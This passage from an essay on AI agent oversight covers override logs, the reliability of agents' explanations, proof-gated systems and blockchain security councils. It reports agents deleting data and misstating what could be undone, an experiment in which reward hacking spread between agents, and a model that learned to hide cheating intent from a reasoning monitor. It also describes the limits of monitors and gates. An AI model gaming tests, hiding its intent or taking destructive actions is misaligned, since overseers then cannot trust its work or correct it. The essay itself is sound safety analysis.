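The Norwegian record systems accepted even a full stop as the reason for an override. An agent can write a relevant, grammatical paragraph every time, whether or not the request makes sense. The log would look much better, but a reviewer would learn little more from it.

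An agent's later explanation of its actions can also be unreliable. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane took this as a confession. The list was accurate about the rules, but the agent wrote it in response to a question, and it may not describe what caused the deletion. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the damage, although The Stack noted that the company's documentation described a way to roll back database changes.

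Anthropic's automatic check on an agent's commands receives what the user wrote and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's reasons or the results its tools returned. Anthropic withholds the reasons because the agent might otherwise make a dangerous command look safe. When Anthropic tried including the withheld material, the check did worse on its test cases. But without it, the check can't always distinguish details that came from a real search from details the agent made up.

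A human approver at the bank could follow the same rule. The approver should check whether the monitoring system shows the database is down and whether the command would repair it, rather than judge how convincing the agent's reason is.

### Whom would the bank punish?

In *Audit Games*, deterrence depends on a penalty that outweighs the gain from misuse, but it is hard to say what an AI agent would lose. The bank can stop using the agent, but other copies of the same model will keep working elsewhere.

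The bank can still punish people, though it isn't obvious which ones. Crane blamed the companies that sold the agent and hosted the data. Amazon blamed the way a person had set up access. Grigorev blamed himself, saying "I don't think Claude is to blame", and changed how he worked. Holding the engineer responsible for her agent would give her a reason to limit its rights, but it would do less to help her catch one bad command among a hundred good ones.

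People also learn from what happens to their colleagues, so a bank might hope that visibly penalizing one AI agent would restrain others. There is now some evidence on whether this works.

### Cheating that spread between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent passed by breaking the rule.

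When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheater had been penalised. Cheating fell only from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

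This looks like rapid normalization. NASA's engineers got used to damaged seals over several years of flights, whereas these agents changed after reading a file once. But Vaid's results suggest that the agents responded to the method as well as to the apparent permission. The record showed them how to pass a test that honest work couldn't pass, and even an unattributed snippet of cheating code raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. The labels also mattered, since the same cheat spread less when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance.

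The effect of seeing an accepted cheat was also easier to remove than a habit on a hospital ward. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but every agent followed the rule on the second.

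These results don't predict how often a bank's agents would misuse an override. None of the agents had elevated access or could do any damage. All the tasks were programming puzzles that rewarded cheating, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model. Behavior also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival did.

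They do suggest that if the bank's agents can read the log of past overrides, the agents may take an unnecessary one that nobody objected to as permission. A review the next morning might come too late to prevent this. In Vaid's teams, the cheating rate after an honest agent's warning was 20% if the system hadn't yet labelled the cheat, but 82% if the system had already accepted it. The bank could keep the log out of its agents' working files, or at least hold back each entry until somebody has reviewed it.

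### Logs, suspension and retraining

Agents are arguably easier to control than staff because an organisation can record everything they do, suspend them at once and retrain them.

Recording is easier in principle because an agent acts only through its tools, and software can log each use. Who can keep a full log depends on who runs the software. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it can't reliably link the separate requests that customers' own agents send to its models, so those customers would have to keep the full log themselves. The bank should give each agent its own identity instead of the engineer's login, so that the log shows which actions were the agent's. Someone still has to read the log. Another AI model could read all of it, which no team of hospital reviewers could do, but Anthropic's automatic check shows that such a model will miss some dangerous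 actions.

Suspension also works better if the agent has its own identity, because the bank can cancel the agent's token without locking out the engineer. Suspension can limit the damage when something goes wrong slowly. Before his database disappeared, Grigorev noticed the agent creating about a hundred resources where he expected five or six and stopped it, but nobody at PocketOS could have stepped in in time.

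Retraining is the strongest part of the reply. If a developer corrects a fault in a model, the correction can reach every agent that uses the new version, whereas disciplining one employee may teach the others nothing. But the bank usually can't retrain the model itself and has to wait for the developer. Penalties in training can also go wrong. Vaid cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. After such training, the bank could still learn from a record of the agent's actions, but the agent's stated reasons would be even less reliable.

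## What does an emergency override do to a proof-gated AI system?

Recording, suspending and retraining an agent all leave some chance that its next command does serious harm. A proof gate is meant to prevent this by blocking any action that hasn't first been proved safe. If people can bypass the gate in an emergency, the proofs cover only the actions that went through it.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

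The fullest case for building AI this way comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can't give enough assurance for very capable systems, because testers may miss a serious failure. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee instead, using three components:

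- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

At the bank, the world model would describe what happens to the payments database when somebody changes a setting or restarts it. The specification might require two complete backups at all times and forbid any change to past payments. The verifier would have to show that an action can't break either rule. It doesn't have to analyze how the AI chose the action.

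The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million.

They also rank specifications by how much safety each would give, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. The gates researchers have built so far are closest to level 3, which consists of hand-written rules for limited properties.

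### The gates built so far

Proving everything an agent does would be slow, so one approach saves the strictest checks for the most dangerous actions. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) scores each proposed action on how many systems it affects, what extra privileges it needs, how sensitive the data is, how hard it is to reverse, and how uncertain the evidence is. A weighted sum of the five scores helps determine which checks apply. Restarting a service that stores no data needs only an automatic policy check. A firewall change needs a panel of automated validators and signatures from people, and an agent can never delete audit logs.

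The resulting certificate is a signed record that the action passed its checks. It doesn't prove that the action is safe, although the checks can use a safety proof as evidence. The scoring can also be wrong, and several modest actions can be dangerous together. He and Yu give the example of an agent that opens a firewall, widens a role, rolls back a service and exports logs, with approval at every step. They tested a prototype on one workstation with simulated targets.

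Other gates rely more directly on proof. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for customer-service agents in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. They proved in advance that their program applies the rules correctly, so it doesn't need a new proof for each action. In simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the gate and none with it. The gate stopped 1,702 attempted calls. The share of tasks completed went from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

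A second test shows how much legitimate work a gate can block. Sankar and colleagues let agents read a customer's data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where few tasks required changes, success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%. Much of the loss therefore came from blocking changes that ordinary work required.

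*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a new proof for every tool call. Its gate, the Airlock, uses the agreed rules, a description of what each tool can do, and what the agent can see to determine what the agent must prove. The agent or a separate program looks for a proof. The design builds on proof-carrying code, a 1997 idea in which a program comes with a safety proof that the recipient checks before running it. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems in Lean but leave open whether agents can find the proofs in time.

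Checking is usually quick. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), which proposes a gate for financial agents, cites an Amazon system that checks an access request in five microseconds on average. A bigger problem than speed is that gates also reject safe actions. The gate in *CAGE* (2026) certified 65% of the actions it could safely have certified in one test on payment data, and 72% of safe transactions in another.

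Some designs also rely partly on detecting violations. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), the software checks one condition before an action and another afterwards. If the second check fails, the agent can't continue, but the action has already happened.

### Why people will want to go round the gate

Suppose the bank's payments database fails at 3 a.m. again, and this time an AI agent handles repairs through a proof gate. As before, the repair is to raise the connection limit and restart the database.

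The agent may not find a proof in time. Ciliberto and colleagues note that no general procedure can settle every statement their gate might require. The database also keeps changing during the search, so the agent must prove that the action will still be safe after a certain number of automatic control steps. Allowing more steps gives the agent more time but makes the statement harder to prove.

The specification may forbid the repair. Suppose one of a bank's rules bans restarting the database while a payment is in progress. The rule is sensible on an ordinary day, but now a failure has left 40 payments half finished, and only a restart will clear them. The gate enforces the bank's rule and blocks the restart, so card payments stay down.

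The world model may be wrong. If the bank upgraded the database last week and nobody updated the model, the gate may reject a safe restart. It is worse if the model wrongly predicts that a restart will leave the backups intact, because the gate then accepts a harmful action with a valid proof. In that case the engineer needs a way to stop an action that the gate has approved.

Finally, the gate may be down. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate, called a broker, that holds the credentials for changing live systems, so agents can't change anything without it. If the broker loses contact with the service that cancels old certificates, it starts refusing every change after about five seconds. If the broker itself fails, agents can't make any changes. Gates also make mistakes when they are running. In the tests by Sankar and colleagues, 72 of the 1,702 stopped calls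 (4%) were due to faults in the software that supplies the gate with facts.

The engineer strictly needs a way around the gate only when the gate is down. The bank could prove common repairs safe in advance, which would help with the time limit. If a rule or the world model is wrong, the engineer could correct it and leave the gate running. In the earlier paper, He and Yu favour something like this. They say emergencies should go through the gate on stricter terms, with narrow permissions, short-lived certificates and a mandatory review.

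But changing a rule can be riskier than overriding it once. If the engineer deletes the ban on restarting the database during payments, the agent can also restart it during Wednesday's lunch hour. A temporary rule change would need an expiry time, like a just-in-time grant.

### What the theorem still covers

The broker paper's main theorem is that an agent can't change a live system unless the change matches a certificate that is valid, unexpired, unrevoked and unused, and conditions haven't shifted too far since the gate issued the certificate. The theorem assumes that live systems accept changes only from the broker and its temporary sessions, and that agents have no standing credentials. It also assumes that break-glass identities are outside the agent's path and share no credentials with it.

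In an emergency, an authorised person signs an override request under a separate policy, and the system sends an alert and permanently records the override. He and Yu argue that this doesn't weaken the theorem, because the agent can't use the override. Their logic is right, since the theorem covers only what agents can do, not changes made by people.

However, the bank's customers need a wider guarantee that nobody, whether an agent or a person, will destroy the payment records. The theorem doesn't cover a tired engineer with emergency rights, or an engineer who runs whatever command the agent suggests. He and Yu acknowledge that it also doesn't show that the certified actions are safe.

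Their override also depends on the broker, which checks the engineer's signature before it carries out her request. The override can therefore help if the cancellation service is unreachable, but not if the broker has failed. For that case, the bank would still need a sealed account that works without the broker.

An override can also undermine later proofs. In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, each proof assumes that the rules already hold and shows that they will still hold during and after the action. If the rules hold at the start and every action has such a proof, they hold throughout. But if a single override breaks a rule, the next proof starts from a false assumption, so later proofs no longer guarantee that the rules hold, even if each proof is valid.

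Suppose the bank requires two complete backups, and the engineer uses an override to delete one because the disk is full. Later, the agent asks to delete the remaining backup. It must prove that this is safe in every situation that obeys the rules and matches what it observes. It observes only one backup, but the rules require two, so no such situation exists. A claim about every member of an empty set is automatically true, so the proof is trivial, and under the paper's definition the gate would allow the deletion.

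This problem doesn't arise in the paper's own design if its assumptions hold, because that design has no override. A bank that added one would have to deal with it, and the paper suggests a way. The Airlock won't take over a session that is already running, and it begins each new session by putting the system into a state that obeys the rules. After an override, the bank could therefore shut the agent out, restore the second backup, and start a new session.

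If a gate relies on a history of past actions, that history must include overrides. One of the retail rules in *LEANGUARD* lets an agent modify an order only once. If a person has already modified the order by another route and the gate has no record of it, the gate could allow a second change.

### Can the guarantee include the override?

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every relevant effect of the AI's environment, which includes people. They suggest listing what people might do, without predicting which they will choose, and proving that the specification holds in every case.

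The bank could treat its engineer this way. If her override gives her full administrator rights, she might destroy both backups, so no valid proof can guarantee that two will always exist. If it lets her only change the connection limit and restart the database, a proof may be possible, as long as neither operation can affect the backups. Tasali and colleagues made the same kind of check for medical devices.

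Where no such proof is possible, the bank can at least state how much the override weakens the guarantee. *Proof of Execution* (2026) includes named error terms in its guarantee to account for assumptions about deployment, such as whether the record of actions is complete. The bank could add a term for overrides and estimate it from the number of overrides.

### A million actions

Suppose a system takes a million high-consequence actions. Each has a one-in-100-million chance of causing serious harm if it goes through the gate, and a one-in-10,000 chance if somebody overrides the gate. If *f* is the share of actions overridden, the expected number of harms is 1,000,000 × [(1 − *f*) × 10⁻⁸ + *f* × 10⁻⁴].

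| Share overridden | Overrides | Expected harms from gated actions | Expected harms from overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.02% | 200 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 17% | 170,000 | 0.008 | 17 | 17 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The two probabilities are invented. The middle shares resemble the Norwegian hospital figures for emergency access and for the everyday exception, but those figures cover hospital staff opening records and are not evidence of how often people would override an AI system's gate.

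The sum is still useful for showing how quickly overrides can come to cause most of the harm. With these probabilities, one override in 10,000 actions doubles the expected harm. At an override rate of 0.02%, overrides cause two-thirds of it. At 17%, making the gated actions ten times safer would change the total expected harm only from 17.008 to 17.001, so the bank would do much better to spend its money on reducing overrides.

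The table leaves out the harm from refusing. An override adds about a one-in-10,000 chance of serious harm, so it is worth allowing if refusing the action is more likely than that to cause equal harm. That is probably true when a hospital's systems are down, but not when an engineer wants to save 20 minutes. Overridden actions may also be riskier than average, because someone who knows the gate will block a dangerous request has a reason to try the override.

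### Six ways to design the override

| Design | What happens at 3 a.m. | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Payments stay down until somebody fixes the gate or its rules | It covers every action |
| Override by people only | The engineer repairs the database herself | It covers the agent's actions, as long as her repair leaves the rules intact |
| Override only to stop safely | She can halt the agent but can't repair the database | It covers every action if the bank has proved that stopping is safe |
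| Simple verified fallback | A small program restores the last working settings and restarts the database | It covers every action if the bank has verified the fallback and the switch to it |
| Override only with a certified compensating action | She can change the setting but can't send money | The system may break a rule until somebody reverses the change |
| Fixed budget of overrides | She can make the repair if any overrides are left | The expected harm from overrides has an upper limit |

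Having no override works best when giving up is acceptable. In the main example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's agent, and if the agent misses the deadline, the gate ends the contract and returns the money it was holding for the agency's fee. A bank whose card payments are down can't accept a refund instead of a repair. The design also can't correct a badly written rule. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, and the gate would enforce it as written, leaving the family with a useless trip.

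Restricting overrides to people keeps the emergency credentials from the agent, but the agent can still influence the people who use them. If the engineer knows little about the database and the agent tells her what to type, she may approve a dangerous command as readily as Anthropic's testers did. The bank could have her work from the monitoring system and a written repair procedure, without consulting the agent.

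A safe stop needs much less trust, because it gives nobody the power to do anything new. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses one as the fallback in a test where an agent works on files. But an agent that stops halfway through moving the payments database to a new server may leave the database unusable, and an attacker who can trigger a stop can easily shut the bank down.

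A simple verified fallback is better when stopping is dangerous. Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture. A complicated controller does the ordinary work, a much simpler one stands by, and a monitor switches to the simpler one before the system leaves its safe range. The simple controller may perform worse, but engineers can verify it. In an aircraft, it might only have to keep the plane level. A database has no obvious equivalent. Restoring the last working settings would fix some failures, but not a full disk or a problem the old settings had caused. Engineers also have to build the fallback before the emergency, so it can't handle a failure nobody foresaw.

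Allowing an override only where the bank has a certified compensating action works well for the 3 a.m. repair. He and Yu already require every proposed action to come with a way to roll it back. As in Povey's design, this rule doesn't work for disclosures or payments abroad. The compensating action also has to work in the state the override leaves behind, which the bank may never have tested.

A fixed budget caps routine use. With the invented probabilities, a budget of 200 overrides per million actions keeps their expected harm to 0.02. But the budget may run out when overrides are needed most, and a thief could use it up on purpose. If a manager can then add more, the limit isn't fixed. The bank could reduce the problem by making dangerous actions use up more of the budget and keeping a reserve for declared emergencies, although somebody would then have to decide what counts as an emergency.

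### Blockchain networks already override proofs

Some proof-gated systems in use outside AI have overrides. For example, a *rollup* is a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions away from the main Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to it. A proof system is supposed to keep out false results, but many rollups also have a security council, a group of people who can overrule or replace the proof system.

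*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025), by a co-founder of Ethereum, describes three stages that differ in when a council can overrule the proofs. At stage 0, a simple majority of the council is enough. At stage 1, at least 75% must agree, and the council must include enough members from outside the main company to block a decision. At stage 2, the council can act only if the proof system provably contradicts itself, and then it can only choose between the conflicting answers.

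Buterin works out which stage is safest if each council member has an independent 10% chance of failing, by signing something wrong and not signing something right. Let *q* be the chance that the proof system fails:

- With a council of seven at stage 0, at least four must fail, and the chance of that is 0.27%.
- With a council of eight at stage 1, the network fails if the proof system fails and at least three members do too, or if at least six members fail. The chance is about 0.038*q* + 0.000023.
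- At stage 2, with a single proof system, the chance is simply *q*.

By these formulas, stage 1 is safer than stage 0 if *q* is below about 7%. Removing the override makes the system safer only if *q* is below about one in 41,000, because above that level the council prevents more failures than it causes.

Buterin cautions that council members don't fail independently, because one hack or threat could affect several of them. That makes the council less reliable and strengthens the case for removing it. But he also warns against moving to stage 2 before the proof system is good enough. He would let any one member delay withdrawals by a week or two to give the others time to act, but changing the system would take six of the eight members.

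Buterin's reason for keeping a council is that a proof system contains a lot of code, and a flaw in it could let an attacker steal all the users' assets. According to *Stages update* from L2BEAT, a site that rates rollups, the 75% threshold at stage 1 gives the proof system at least half of the power.

Councils use their powers for more than repairing proofs. One example is Arbitrum One, a stage 1 rollup according to L2BEAT. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that the council fixed a software bug in October 2025, about two hours after hearing of it. In May 2026 the council took nearly three days to fix a flaw in the network's governance software, according to its *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). A month earlier, it had frozen about 30,766 ETH (Ethereum's currency) held by someone who had exploited another project, KelpDAO. It did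 this by temporarily replacing part of the network's software and then restoring the original.

Freezing stolen money is a different use of the power from fixing broken software, even if many people would approve of it. *Beyond Stage 2*, which argues for rollups that nobody can stop, gives other examples. In June 2024 the rollup Linea stopped producing blocks and censored an attacker's accounts. In January 2025 Soneium blocked trading in a cryptocurrency that may have infringed a trademark. The networks' operators, not always councils, took these actions, but the cases show how a power to intervene can spread from security to commercial disputes.

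Some designers have tried to limit this. Under L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, the council of a mature rollup should act quickly only on bugs the blockchain itself can detect. Polygon zkEVM, for example, can enter an emergency mode if somebody submits two different valid proofs for the same transactions. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes pauses that expire automatically. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Buterin would make the council wait 30 days before changing the main proof systems, with a possible exception for a provable contradiction.

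These limits would be hard to copy at the bank. A computer can detect a contradiction between two proofs, but a specification that forbids a necessary repair contains no contradiction. An emergency mode that requires either a contradiction or a 30-day delay wouldn't open at 3 a.m.

### Does any override void the guarantee?

People who oppose overrides can argue that a guarantee with an exception isn't the guarantee anybody wanted. An attacker who can't defeat the proof system will try to deceive or bribe the people who can overrule it. Overrides may also become routine, as they did in hospitals. In the table, routine use raises the expected harm from 0.01 to 17. An override is even worse if the gate enforces an agreement between two parties, because the family can hire the travel agency's agent without trusting the agency only if the agency can't overrule the gate.

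The opposing argument is that people will switch off a gate that has no override. A manager whose business has stopped won't wait for a better specification. In the read-only test in *LEANGUARD*, agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, and few companies would tolerate a gate like that for long. Even without an official override, whoever administers the computers the gate runs on may be able to bypass it. At the bank, an administrator could give the agent direct access to the database, and the gate's log would have no record of it.

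To compare these risks using the invented numbers, suppose a gate has no override and there is a chance *s* that people switch it off for all million actions. The average number of harms is then 0.01 × (1 − *s*) + 100*s*. This is more than the 0.03 harms with rare overrides if *s* is above about 0.02%, but more than the 17 with routine overrides only if *s* is above about 17%. The case for an override is therefore strong if the bank can keep overrides rare and weak otherwise.

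Opponents of overrides are right that if the bank has a broad one, such as a sealed account with full administrator rights, it can't honestly claim that nothing will break the specification. But they go too far if they mean that the bank can't claim anything useful. It can still make its claim about what the agent can do by itself, provided that somebody checks that the rules hold again before the agent resumes work.

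The bank can also choose differently for each action. It makes sense to let the engineer override the gate, within narrow limits, to change a setting and restart the database, because delay is harmful and mistakes are mostly reversible. An override is of little use for destroying the last backup, since hardly any emergency requires that and nobody can undo it. For large payments abroad, the bank can keep its second approver and also require the proof.
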